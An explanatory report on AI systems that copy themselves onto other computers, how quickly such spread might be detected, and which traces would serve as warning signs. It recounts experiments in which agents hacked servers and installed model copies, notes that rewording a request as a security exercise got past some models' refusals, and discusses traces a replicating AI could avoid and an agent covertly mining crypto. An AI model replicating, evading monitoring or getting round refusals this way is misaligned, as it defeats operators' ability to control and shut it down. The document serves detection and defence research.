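# Observable signs of autonomously replicating AI and how quickly they would be detected

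## Autonomously replicating AI and why the time before detection matters

An AI system replicates autonomously when it sets up working copies of itself on other computers without human direction or permission. Researchers worry about this because a program running in many places on other people's machines is much harder for an operator to switch off than one running in a single place. Nobody has confirmed a case in the wild. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, still classed full escape as hypothetical in October 2026, although AI agents had by then broken into outside systems and out of a test environment. Almost all the evidence on replication comes from laboratory experiments.

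A replicating AI would need computers to run on and, in most cases, accounts, money and a network connection. The people who supply these keep records, such as a cloud company's customer files or a network operator's traffic logs. Someone might recognise signs of the AI in these records within an hour, or the records might go unread for months. The number of copies that exist by the time the AI is detected depends heavily on this delay.

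### Weights, inference and agents

A trained language model is stored as a file of numbers called model weights. The file for Qwen3.5-122B, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba, is about 119 gigabytes. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. For a model of that size, inference requires graphics processing units (GPUs), specialised processors of the kind used in data centres.

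Weights alone only turn text into more text. To make an AI agent, a developer wraps the model in an ordinary program called a scaffold or harness. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a report from the AI-testing nonprofit METR, describes the usual loop. The program sends the model a goal and a list of possible actions, and the model writes the action to take next. The program carries out that action, for instance by running a command or opening a web page, then adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model for another round. A complete copy of an agent therefore consists of the weights, the software that runs them, the harness, and the prompt that holds the goal.

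### What does not count as autonomous replication

Conventional computer worms have copied themselves from machine to machine for decades, as the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly notes in Digi24's *Un studiu a observat cum sistemele IA se pot autoreproduce*. O'Reilly knows of nobody who has done this in the wild with a language model running on the captured machines. A conventional worm has only the abilities its programmers built in. In 2016, Mirai assembled a botnet (a group of hijacked machines under common control) from home routers and cameras. It could infect many kinds of device, but people had to adapt it to each new chip design. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who co-wrote a study of Mirai, says in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (2026) that the new prospect is an AI doing that work itself. Bailey does not think that the AI company Anthropic, which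 published experiments on the subject in October 2026, demonstrated this convincingly.

Bailey also objects to calling a model "self-replicating" when it is split across many devices, because no single device holds the whole program. The objection is fair, and counting running instances avoids the problem. Playtech's *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă* describes an experiment in which Anthropic ran a model across 15 cheap Android TV devices, which counts as one copy by this method.

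An agent that escapes a test environment has not necessarily replicated. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, but Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports no new copies on outside machines. Engineers have so far limited the damage from such incidents by switching the models off, according to Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian summary of reporting by TechCrunch. Switching the models off would no longer work if copies were running elsewhere.

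Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought criminals using AI as a tool were the bigger concern. A human culprit has a name and a bank account, and the police can arrest them. However, criminal use and autonomous replication can overlap, because a person could deliberately launch a replicating agent and then lose control of it. A network operator might be unable to tell from the traffic whether a person or the AI had started it.

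### Four ways to get computing power

The most obvious way to get hardware is to rent it. Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller Alibaba model used in the experiments below, runs on a single data-centre GPU that cloud companies rent out for $1 to $2 an hour, or very roughly $700 to $1,400 a month. The sum is small, but Albeu notes that server companies usually ask for a means of payment and sometimes proof of identity. The cloud company then has a customer account and a record of use, and a bank, card company or cryptocurrency exchange may have a record of the payment.

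An AI that hijacks machines does not have to pay for computing or open an account. The machine's owner and the operator of its network then hold the traces of its activity. Few servers on the public internet have GPUs good enough to run a capable model, so researchers have begun to ask whether groups of household devices could run one together.

An AI could also replicate on its developer's own hardware, where the weights, GPUs and software for running models are already in place. Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TechCrunch, in Albeu's account, that unauthorised copying may be most likely there. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined a related possibility, the "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR, which had access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and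 OpenAI, concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very robust. It expected that to change substantially within months. An agent can also misuse a developer's machines without copying itself. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that a team affiliated with Alibaba discovered an agent trying to mine cryptocurrency during its training. In such cases, the developer may be the only organisation with any record of the activity.

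Finally, an agent can call a commercial AI service instead of running its own copy of the model's weights. In the agents that Kinniment and colleagues tested, a harness on one machine sent text to OpenAI's or Anthropic's servers and received the model's answer. Such an agent copies only its harness, a small program that needs no GPU, so a network operator has no hundred-gigabyte transfer of weights to notice. But the agent depends on an account that the AI company can close, and every prompt passes through that company's servers.

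No single organisation can see all four. A bank has no record of a hijacked server, and a cloud company has no logs from inside an AI developer's own data centre.

### From separate skills to a working chain

In July 2023, METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, proposed "autonomous replication and adaptation" as a threat to test for, according to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). Under the definition in the report by Kinniment and colleagues, a system must be able to make money, turn money or other resources into computing power, install its own weights and scaffold on new machines and improve itself, and notice when a strategy has failed and try another. It need not be able to steal its own weights, because the researchers wanted a threshold that would still be meaningful if someone had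 already stolen and leaked them. They tested four agents, using GPT-4 and an early Claude, on twelve tasks easier than replication. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, and the researchers judged them far from the threshold.

RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute built in 2025, divided autonomous replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, installing them on new computers, and staying in operation. Given ten attempts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a recent Anthropic model, succeeded more than half the time in 15 of 20 task families. According to Playtech's account, the models could start up cloud resources but struggled to pass customer identity checks and to set up installations that kept running. RepliBench scored each skill separately, so its results could not show whether an agent could combine them.

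Others tested copying from start to finish, but on machines the agent already controlled. In a December 2024 study from Fudan University, two models were told to copy themselves. One succeeded in five of ten trials and the other in nine, according to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*.

Earlier work had not required the agent to break into the other machine before copying itself. Palisade Research, a laboratory in Berkeley, filled this gap in May 2026 with *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers set up two isolated environments on a GPU server, one for the agent and one for a target, and joined them by a private network. They planted one security weakness, drawn from four common classes, in the target's web application and stored login details for the machine behind it. They then gave the agent a single prompt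 to break in, obtain those details and install a complete copy of a model and its harness. After that no human took part. A run counted as a success only if the new copy responded to test queries, which the agent itself sent as its last step.

| Model | Weights it copied | Working copies / runs without a refusal | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 / 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 / 37 | 16% |
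| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 / 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 / 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 / 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 / 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 9 / 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 0 / 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 4 / 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 / 48 | 33% |

The rise from 6% to 81% took less than a year of model releases. Claude and GPT agents have no access to their own weights, so they installed somebody else's model. Only the Qwen models copied their own weights. The rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task, which GPT-5.4 did in 46 of 82 runs and Opus 4.6 in 4 of 40. Air and colleagues found that rewording a request, for example as a security exercise, could get around the Qwen models' refusals.

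The Claude models rarely failed to break into the target. Opus 4 gained full control in all 36 of its runs, but transferred the weights in only 8 and ended with 2 working copies. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 runs, transferred the weights in all 35, and got 29 copies working. Over the year, the models got better at the long task of transferring and installing a very large piece of software. The targets were too easy to show whether the models had also got better at breaking in.

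The test environments were easy by design. They had no web application firewalls or intrusion detection, and they kept the machine's login details where real websites rarely do. The models were also told which machine to attack. O'Reilly thought the results would look far less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues did not test whether the models could find reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs, which they concede is probably the main bottleneck in the real world. However, the models they tested are no longer the newest. Transformer reports that by the summer of 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol.

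The experiment measured whether agents can replicate when told to, which is little evidence of whether they would do so unprompted. Air and colleagues cite mixed evidence on unprompted replication. By December 2025, the UK institute had reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. In another study, however, more than half of the models tried to replicate when they had access to a server cluster and were under operational pressure.

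Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. In the isolated environments, copies of Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy on a second target in 9% of runs, and on a third in 6%. The researchers then rented four machines from three companies, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B once on the Canadian machine. The agent broke into the American machine and installed itself there. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the next copy did the same to the Indian one. Each machine had a different weakness to find. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped the experiment, with the last copy working.

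Palisade built a public simulator that extrapolates from the replication times and success rates measured in the experiment. It lets every copy make more copies and assumes that targets never run out. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that, with the figures for Opus, the simulator produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours. Palisade calls this an upper limit. Going from one copy to 13,000 takes between thirteen and fourteen doublings, or one about every 53 minutes. Air and colleagues compare the speed of replication with a 2024 figure from the security firm Mandiant, a median of 10 days for organisations to detect an intrusion. Ten days at the simulator's pace would allow about 270 doublings, producing vastly more copies than there are computers on Earth. The supply of usable machines would limit the speed of replication long before then, and nobody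 has measured how fast an AI could find them.

The delay before detection would matter even if the true rate of growth were orders of magnitude slower. If someone catches an AI within an hour of its first unauthorised act, there is one machine to switch off, perhaps two, and the incident is minor. An AI whose copies doubled only once a month would have 64 of them after half a year, possibly under different owners and in different countries, and anyone trying to stop it would have to find every one. Infections that spread before symptoms appear, as COVID-19 did far more than SARS, pose a similar problem. The difficulty of stopping a replicating AI depends on how long the first copies could run before anyone recognised them, and how many more they could make in that time.

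## Detection latency and how much spread it allows

Detection latency is the time from an AI's first unauthorised act until someone recognises what is happening. Nobody has measured it for an AI replicating in the wild, but epidemiologists have studied the same problem in infectious diseases, and network researchers studied it in the computer worms of the early 2000s. Their results, combined with replication times, give an idea of how many copies an AI could make before anyone noticed and how fast a response would have to be.

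### From a trace to a response

Suppose an AI breaks into a company's GPU server and installs a copy of itself there. Copying the weights onto the server leaves a trace, but that alone doesn't alert anyone. Seven things have to happen before anyone stops the copy. The times in this example are invented.

| Stage | What happens | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | The weights start to arrive at the server | Minutes |
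| Recorded | A network log notes a very large transfer | Seconds |
| Flagged | Monitoring software marks the transfer as unusual | 1 hour |
| Read | An analyst opens the alert | 2 days |
| Recognised | Someone realises that an AI has copied itself | 3 weeks |
| Attributed | Investigators work out where the copy came from | 1 week |
| Acted on | The company shuts the copy down and warns others | 1 day |

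Detection latency ends at recognition, after a little over 23 days. Attribution and action take another eight days, during which copies on other machines can keep replicating.

Because the times for each stage add up, the longest stage largely determines the total. Even if better software flagged the transfer within a second, the company would still need 23 days to recognise what had happened. If the analyst understood the alert on first reading it, the latency would fall to about two days. That would be hard for an analyst at a company that works with AI, where, as Air and colleagues point out, large model transfers and new inference servers are routine.

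The last stage, fixing the affected machines, can also be the slow one. In July 2001 the Code Red worm infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours. According to *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003), it took sixteen days to fix the vulnerability on most of the affected machines, and thousands were still vulnerable after six weeks. Detecting the worm a few minutes earlier would not have sped up these fixes.

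### Growth during the undetected window

If an AI starts as one copy and the number of copies doubles at regular intervals, then after a latency L there are

N = 2^(L/D)

copies, where D is the doubling time. The 53-minute doubling time from Palisade's simulator is close to the pace of the real four-machine chain, in which the agent needed about 50 minutes for each successful hop, according to The Decoder.

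A real AI would probably spread more slowly, so it makes sense to also consider an assumed doubling time of three days. For comparison, Ren, Li and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Evidence for pre‐symptomatic transmission of coronavirus disease 2019* that COVID-19 cases in China outside Hubei province doubled every 5.3 days in early 2020.

| Detection latency | Copies, doubling every 3 days | Copies, doubling every 53 minutes |
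|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 | 2 |
| 3 days | 2 | No targets left (81 doublings) |
| 12 days | 16 | No targets left (326 doublings) |
| 3 months | No targets left (30 doublings, or a billion copies) | No targets left (over 2,400 doublings) |

The formula no longer applies once the AI runs out of machines that it can reach, break into and run on. Suppose there were 75,000 such machines, about as many as the Slammer worm is known to have infected in 2003. An AI doubling every 53 minutes would use them up in roughly 14 hours, and one doubling every three days would take seven weeks. With only 1,000 machines, the times would be 9 hours and 30 days, because a pool 75 times smaller allows only about six fewer doublings.

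In practice, growth slows before the last machine is taken, because more and more attempts land on machines that already have a copy. Moore and colleagues describe this for worms with the equation

di/dt = βi(1 − i)

where i is the infected fraction of the vulnerable machines and β is the rate at which one infected machine would infect others if all of them were still vulnerable. While i is small, growth is almost exactly exponential. By the time half the machines are infected, each one is producing new infections at half its original rate. An AI that rents its hardware might run out of money first. At $1 to $2 an hour for each GPU, 1,000 copies of a small model would cost $24,000 to $48,000 a day.

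Faster detection therefore helps only if it comes while the AI is still spreading. At the 53-minute rate, cutting the latency from three months to three days would not reduce the spread, since the AI would have taken every available machine on the first day. At the three-day rate, the same cut would leave two copies to find instead of copies on every machine the AI could reach.

### The number of copies at first detection

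Assuming a fixed detection latency is a simplification, because each copy leaves its own traces and more copies give people more chances to notice one.

Suppose that someone notices any given copy with a constant chance h per day, and that the number of copies grows smoothly at a rate r, which equals ln 2 divided by the doubling time. Starting from one copy, there are N = e^(rt) copies after t days. The total chance of discovery builds up with every copy and every day it runs. Adding up h for all the copies from the start to time t gives h(N − 1)/r, so the probability that nobody has noticed anything yet is

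e^(−h(N − 1)/r)

Setting this to one half gives the median number of copies at first detection:

N = 1 + r·ln 2/h

If h = 1/90, a single copy that never replicated would run for 90 days on average before anyone noticed it. With a three-day doubling time, r is 0.23 per day and the median number of copies at first detection is about 15, which the AI reaches after 12 days. With a 53-minute doubling time, r is 18.8 per day and the median is about 1,200 copies, reached after nine hours. The number also varies a good deal by chance, and in one case out of ten it would be above 49 at the slower rate and above 3,900 at the faster one.

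The faster AI is detected sooner, but it has 80 times as many copies when it is detected as the slower one does. A short latency can mean that monitoring is good, but it can also mean that the AI had become too numerous to miss.

Trapman and Bootsma (2008), in *A useful relationship between epidemiology and queueing theory*, proved a more exact result for a standard epidemic model. If health workers detect infectious people at a constant rate per head, the number infectious at the first detection follows a geometric distribution, in which each larger number is less likely than the one before it by the same factor. For copies that never stop running, the average number at first detection is 1 + r/h, or about 22 copies at the slower rate and 1,700 at the faster. The chance that someone detects the original before it has made a copy is h/(r + h), which is almost 5% for the AI that doubles every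 three days and about 1 in 1,700 for the faster one.

By the same formula, someone would have to notice each copy within about six days on average to keep the median at two copies if the AI doubled every three days, and in less than two hours if it doubled every 53 minutes.

These figures depend on strong assumptions. One is that each copy is discovered independently of the others. That might be roughly true of fifteen copies on hijacked servers at fifteen companies, but fifteen copies on one rented account would probably be discovered together or not at all. Another is that the chance h stays constant. It could fall if the AI learned to leave fewer traces, or rise after a public warning.

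The formula also leaves out any fixed delay between noticing a copy and acting on it. Such a delay multiplies the number of copies. If an alert about the slower AI waits 12 days for a response, the median rises from 15 copies to about 250. At the faster rate, if an alert arrives at the start of an eight-hour night and no one responds until morning, there would be more than 600,000 copies by then, provided there were enough machines to run them.

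Detecting a copy on one hijacked server does not reveal where the others are. The server's logs may record which machine attacked it and which machines it went on to attack, so investigators could follow the chain in both directions. But they would need help from the owner of every machine along the way, and a missed copy could start the spread again.

### When isolating cases is enough

Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, found that three quantities determine whether isolating people as they fall ill is enough to end an outbreak. R₀ is the average number of people that one case infects when nobody is immune and nobody intervenes. θ is the share of that transmission that comes from people who don't yet have symptoms or never develop them. ε is the effectiveness of isolation, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect).

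Isolation cannot prevent the share θ, because health workers do not yet know whom to isolate. Of the remaining share, 1 − θ, it prevents a fraction ε. The outbreak shrinks if each case still infects fewer than one other person on average:

R₀[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − ε)] < 1

Fraser and colleagues write the left side as R₀(1 − ε + εθ), which is the same expression multiplied out. If isolation is perfect, the condition becomes θ < 1/R₀, meaning that an infected person passes the disease to fewer than one other person, on average, before falling ill.

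For SARS, which spread in 2003, Fraser and colleagues put R₀ at 2 to 4 and θ at less than 11%. Even 11% was generous, because they chose assumptions that made θ as large as possible and knew of no confirmed transmission before symptoms. For COVID-19, *Temporal dynamics in viral shedding and transmissibility of COVID-19* (He and colleagues, 2020) estimated θ at 44% from 77 pairs of people in which one person infected the other. *Identifying the optimal rapid antigen test for screening* mainly assumes an R₀ of 3, a common value for COVID-19, and also tests values from 1.5 to 6. Setting R₀ to 3 for both diseases shows how much difference θ makes by itself.

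| | θ | New cases per case, perfect isolation | 90% effective | 75% effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 11% | 0.33 | 0.60 | Just under 1 |
| COVID-19 | 44% | 1.32 | 1.49 | 1.74 |

Isolating patients could have stopped SARS if isolation was 75% effective, or 84% effective if R₀ was really 4, but even perfect isolation would not have stopped COVID-19. *Infectious disease outbreak controllability* (Thompson, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) still gives this difference as a key reason why the world contained SARS while the virus behind COVID-19 continues to circulate.

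The result for COVID-19 is less certain than the table suggests. With R₀ at 3, the limit for θ is one third, and He and colleagues gave a range of 25% to 69%, which falls on both sides of that limit. *COVID-19 infectivity profile correction* reports that their calculation had dropped two data points, but arrives at about 45% with them restored. The review *Pathogenesis, Symptomatology, and Transmission of SARS-CoV-2* gives a range of 30% to 57%. At 30%, perfect isolation would barely have contained the virus, and 90% effective isolation would have failed.

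Another problem is that the measured value of θ depends on how quickly health workers isolate patients. Patients who are isolated quickly infect fewer people after falling ill, so a larger share of the remaining transmission comes before symptoms. In China's Hunan province, that share rose from 51% to 77% after the authorities began intensive contact tracing and isolation, according to *Infectivity, susceptibility, and risk factors associated with SARS-CoV-2 transmission*. He and colleagues' data also came from places with active case finding and quarantine, which may have raised their estimate of 44%. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* concludes that θ must be combined with a value of R₀ from the same point in the outbreak to predict whether isolation will work.

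Fraser and colleagues assumed that isolation happens as soon as symptoms appear, but real health systems are slower. In Hong Kong, delays of two days or more between falling ill with SARS and reaching hospital persisted throughout the outbreak. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* describes a COVID-19 simulation that included such delays and produced a much more pessimistic result. With R₀ above 2.5, isolation and contact tracing together succeeded only when less than 1% of transmission came before symptoms.

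Fraser and colleagues account for delay by redefining θ as the share of transmission that occurs before isolation, rather than before symptoms, so any delay makes θ larger. If an analyst takes two days to respond to an alert about a replicating AI, every copy the AI makes in those two days counts toward θ, just as it would if the AI had left no trace. The estimate of θ for smallpox also depends on whether doctors isolate patients at the first fever or wait for the rash, and an AI's θ would similarly depend on which traces people were prepared to act on.

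Slow spread does not guarantee control either. HIV takes years to cause obvious illness, and Fraser and colleagues estimated that more than 80% of transmission occurs before then. With θ at 80%, even perfect isolation fails if R₀ is above 1.25. They concluded that self-isolation and contact tracing of AIDS patients would have done little to control the early pandemic. An AI that doubled only every few weeks could be just as hard to stop if each copy ran for months before anyone recognised it.

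### Where the comparison with disease fails

Software has no equivalent of a virus's fairly predictable incubation period. For COVID-19, the median was 4.6 days in Ren and colleagues' data, and health officials could plan around it. An AI might trigger an alarm in its first minute or leave no recognisable sign for months, depending on what it did and who was keeping records. A value of θ from one incident would therefore be little help in predicting the next, especially if a different model was involved.

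People also stop infecting others when they recover or die. A copy of an AI can go on replicating until someone shuts it down or it loses its hardware. Without an intervention, there is no limit to how many copies it could eventually make, so R₀ is infinite and θ has no meaning. A similar criterion still applies, though. If each copy makes new ones at rate r and is found and removed at rate h, it makes r/h others on average before its removal. The number of copies falls only if h is greater than r, which means that the average time to remove a copy must be shorter than the average time it takes to make another. That time is 4.3 days if the number of copies doubles every three days, and 76 minutes if it doubles every 53 minutes. At the detection rate assumed earlier, one in 90 days, even the slower AI would make about 21 new copies for each one removed.

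Copies of an AI, unlike viruses, might cooperate, for example by dividing up the work of finding targets or sharing money that one of them had made. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) proposes that collaboration creates a population threshold for takeoff, drawing on the ecology of Allee effects, in which members of a small population do badly because there are too few others around. If such a threshold exists, a handful of copies might struggle or die out, and growth would speed up once there were enough of them. Early detection would then matter even more than the simple doubling formula implies. Copies in contact with one another might also notice when one went silent and move before investigators reached them.

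AI agents can spread harmful behaviour without copying themselves. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies an epidemic model to separate sessions of AI agents that pass messages to one another. A session can go rogue spontaneously or after receiving text from a rogue session, and it keeps passing such text on until it recovers or someone contains it. This is not autonomous replication, because only text spreads and the weights stay where they are, so it would not produce the large file transfers that might reveal replication. Nobody has yet measured R₀ for it. The researchers tested single sessions and single handoffs, and they say that measuring a whole cascade will take experiments on monitored clusters of agents.

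### How fast people had to react to worms

Computer worms are closer to a replicating AI than viruses are, and there are good records of how they spread. The fastest was Slammer, which attacked Microsoft database software on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. In *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), the same researchers counted about 75,000 infected machines and thought the true number was higher. At its early pace, Slammer would have reached 75,000 in little more than two minutes. It slowed after about three minutes because its own traffic had clogged the networks.

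Slammer was easy to recognise and block because it always used the same network port, which few other programs needed. Many sites were filtering it out within an hour. *Inside the Slammer Worm* rightly describes this as a quick response, but the filters did nothing to limit the spread because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected when the first filters came into use.

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues studied how quickly a defence must react to contain a worm. Their reaction time includes detecting the worm, alerting every participant in the defence and activating the defence. They simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and each infected machine trying ten random internet addresses a second. They counted a defence as successful if it held the worm to 1% of the vulnerable machines for 24 hours in 95% of simulations.

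One possible defence, blocking infected machines one at a time as they were discovered, worked only if the reaction time was under 20 minutes. An infected machine trying ten of the internet's 4.3 billion addresses a second hits a vulnerable one about every 20 minutes, so blocking it sooner usually stops it from infecting another. This is the same condition as in the disease model, where each case must cause fewer than one more.

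The other defence was to find something common to every copy of the worm and block all traffic containing it. The first detection then protects everybody, so defenders had up to two hours. Against a worm ten times as fast, they would have 18 minutes with this method and 3 minutes if they blocked machines individually. A worm a hundred times as fast would leave them 2 minutes even with the better method. Moore and colleagues noted that human administrators could not routinely intervene within a day during Code Red, and concluded that a defence would have to be automatic.

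An AI spreads more slowly than these worms. Slammer fit in a single 404-byte packet, while the weights of Qwen3.5-122B are about 300 million times larger. Even the 53-minute doubling time from Palisade's simulator is longer than Code Red's 37 minutes. If the number of copies of a real AI doubled every few days, human responders would have time to act, provided someone had recognised it.

Finding something that all copies have in common may be harder, though. Moore and colleagues warned that a worm that kept changing its own code could make their better method no faster than blocking machines one by one. In Air and colleagues' experiments, the agents transferred the weights in several ways and set up each copy with different file locations, startup scripts and settings. The copies varied because the agents worked out each installation for themselves, not because they were trying to hide, but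 a rule written for one copy might still miss the next. The weights themselves would be a better thing to look for, but when the model is publicly available, many legitimate users have the same file.

The simulations also showed that reacting quickly is of limited use if too few organisations take part. With a two-hour reaction time, the Code Red-like worm still reached more than a quarter of vulnerable machines when 75% of customer networks blocked it. Filtering by the 40 best-connected internet providers held it below 5%, because so much traffic passes through them. A worm ten times as fast still reached at least 18% of vulnerable machines when the top 100 providers filtered it, however quickly they reacted, by spreading through the 0.3% of routes between networks that they did not cover.

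## What makes a trace a usable warning sign

Network operators could recognise Slammer because few other programs used its port. A replicating AI would mostly do things that many people and programs also do, such as renting GPUs, downloading models and logging in to servers at night. A trace is a useful warning sign only if it appears more often when such an AI is present.

### Signatures, anomalies and known bad addresses

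A signature is an observable trace that is more likely if a replicating AI is present than if it is not. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely:

LR = P(trace | replicating AI) / P(trace | no replicating AI)

Once the trace is seen, the odds that an AI is present are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. As an invented example, suppose 80% of servers with a new copy receive more than 100 gigabytes in one night, and 2% of ordinary servers do. The ratio is 40, so odds of one to a million become one to 25,000. If the ratio is 1, the odds don't change, so even an alarming trace is useless as a warning sign.

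The ratio also depends on where the trace appears. At a company that works with AI, half of all servers might receive that much data on a given night, which would lower the ratio to 1.6. On a dentist's server, the same transfer would be much stronger evidence.

Unusual behaviour is not always a useful warning sign, because it may be as rare among replicating AIs as among ordinary customers. For example, it is unusual for a customer to suddenly move all its work to another country, but a replicating AI may be no more likely to do that than anyone else. Security companies have long tried to flag odd behaviour by servers and browsers automatically. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) quotes an AI security engineer as saying, "We never really succeeded at that." The engineer had found that rules written by people for known threats worked better.

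Many of those rules rely on indicators of compromise, such as the address of a criminal's server or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. Harmless machines rarely match one, so the likelihood ratio is very high. But an indicator works only if somebody has seen the threat before and the indicator hasn't changed since. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report led by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describe a malicious program called PROMPTFLUX that prompts Google's Gemini model to rewrite the program's entire source code every hour, so a fingerprint of the file would be out of date within the hour.

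### Traces that an AI cannot avoid

With no confirmed case to study, Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest working backwards from what an attacking agent has to do. A replicating AI has to run inference somewhere, so it can choose which of two kinds of trace to leave but cannot avoid both. If the weights are on the machine it occupies, that machine's processors have to work hard, and the weights file had to be transferred there unless it was already present. If the weights are elsewhere, the machine has to contact the model repeatedly.

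Other traces come from carelessness. Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (2026) describes automated traffic on a telephone company's website that looked like ordinary desktop browsers. When a new browser version came out, the company's customers took about two weeks to adopt it. The share of automated traffic using the new version rose from almost none to about 98% in 48 hours, evidently because one operator was updating all its bots together. The operator could have removed this clue by spreading the updates over two weeks.

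Finding an unavoidable trace can be weak evidence, because harmless accounts may leave it too. Suppose that 99% of copies leave a certain trace, but so do 10% of harmless accounts. Finding it multiplies the odds that an account belongs to a copy by only about ten. Not finding it is more informative, since that divides the odds by 90. Now suppose that 5% of copies make a mistake that appears in only one harmless account in 100,000. Finding the mistake multiplies the odds by 5,000, but not finding it barely changes them, and 19 copies in 20 go unnoticed. An observer would want to look for both kinds of trace, though the second will probably disappear as AI systems improve.

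### Why most alerts would be false

Imagine a cloud company with 10 million accounts, of which a replicating AI controls 10. The company has a test that catches 99% of the AI's accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. These numbers are invented, and the test is probably better than any that exists.

| What triggers an alert | Rogue accounts flagged | Harmless accounts flagged | Alerts that are real |
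|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 9.9 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two independent signals, each as good as the first | 9.8 | 10 | About half |
| Two signals that often occur together in harmless accounts | 9.8 | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

The test's likelihood ratio of 990 is high, but still too low to overcome starting odds of a million to one against. If an analyst needed half an hour for each alert, checking them all would take 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of one person's work. Catching every rogue account instead of 99% of them would hardly help, but cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would reduce the alerts to about 1,000. Half the alerts are real when the likelihood ratio is about equal to the number of harmless accounts for each rogue one.

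The share of alerts that are false falls as the AI spreads. With 1,000 rogue accounts instead of 10, the same test would produce about 11,000 alerts, and one in eleven would be real. The share is therefore highest at the beginning, when detection would do the most good.

Requiring two signals greatly reduces false alerts if the signals are independent, meaning that an account with one is no more likely than similar accounts to have the other. Only one harmless account in a million would then have both. In practice, signals often share a cause. For example, a start-up that trains models may use GPUs heavily and also transfer huge files at night. The table's last row assumes that a tenth of the harmless accounts with the first signal also have the second, which raises the number of false alerts to 1,000.

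Requiring a second signal also delays detection, because the company has to wait for the slower of the two. The company would also miss any AI that shows only one. If each signal appeared independently in 60% of rogue accounts, requiring both would catch only 36% of them.

It helps if the second signal is of a different kind. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested ways to detect AI agents that employees run on company computers without approval. They argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", a program that does the same things but talks to an ordinary online service instead of an AI model. In their tests on a Windows workstation, two rules based on behaviour alone wrongly flagged every twin. Their own detector, which also checks which service the program connects to, flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most of its runs.

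The tests covered only nine harmless workloads, each run five times. Even with no false positives, so few tests could not rule out a false positive rate of several per cent. A cloud company with 10 million accounts would need a rate closer to one in a million.

### Twelve traces rated by experts

*Signals in the Noise*, published in June 2026, is the broadest attempt so far to list the traces an AI outside human control might leave. It came from the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact. Bollinger and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, AI safety and open-source investigation (research using public information). They promised not to name the people they quoted.

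They considered an AI that escapes and acquires resources for itself, and an AI that an institution has legitimately installed but that goes beyond what it was supposed to do. They then rated 12 traces by how feasible each would be to observe and how much it would reveal.

| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Published conversations in which an AI disobeys or manipulates its user | High | High |
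| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task requires | High | High |
| Traffic to commercial AI services | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that conceal what the AI is really doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or replication across infrastructure | Low (high with regulatory access) | High |
| Purchasing records, budgets and official filings that show an institution drifting | High | Medium |
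| Activity in public code repositories, including leaked keys | High | Medium |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| Security records of companies that supply AI agents | Medium | Medium |
| Habits in how agents set up servers, such as favourite domain names | Medium | Medium |
| Strange chains of decisions | Medium | Medium |
| Non-stop activity at an inhuman pace | Medium | Low (easily mimicked) |

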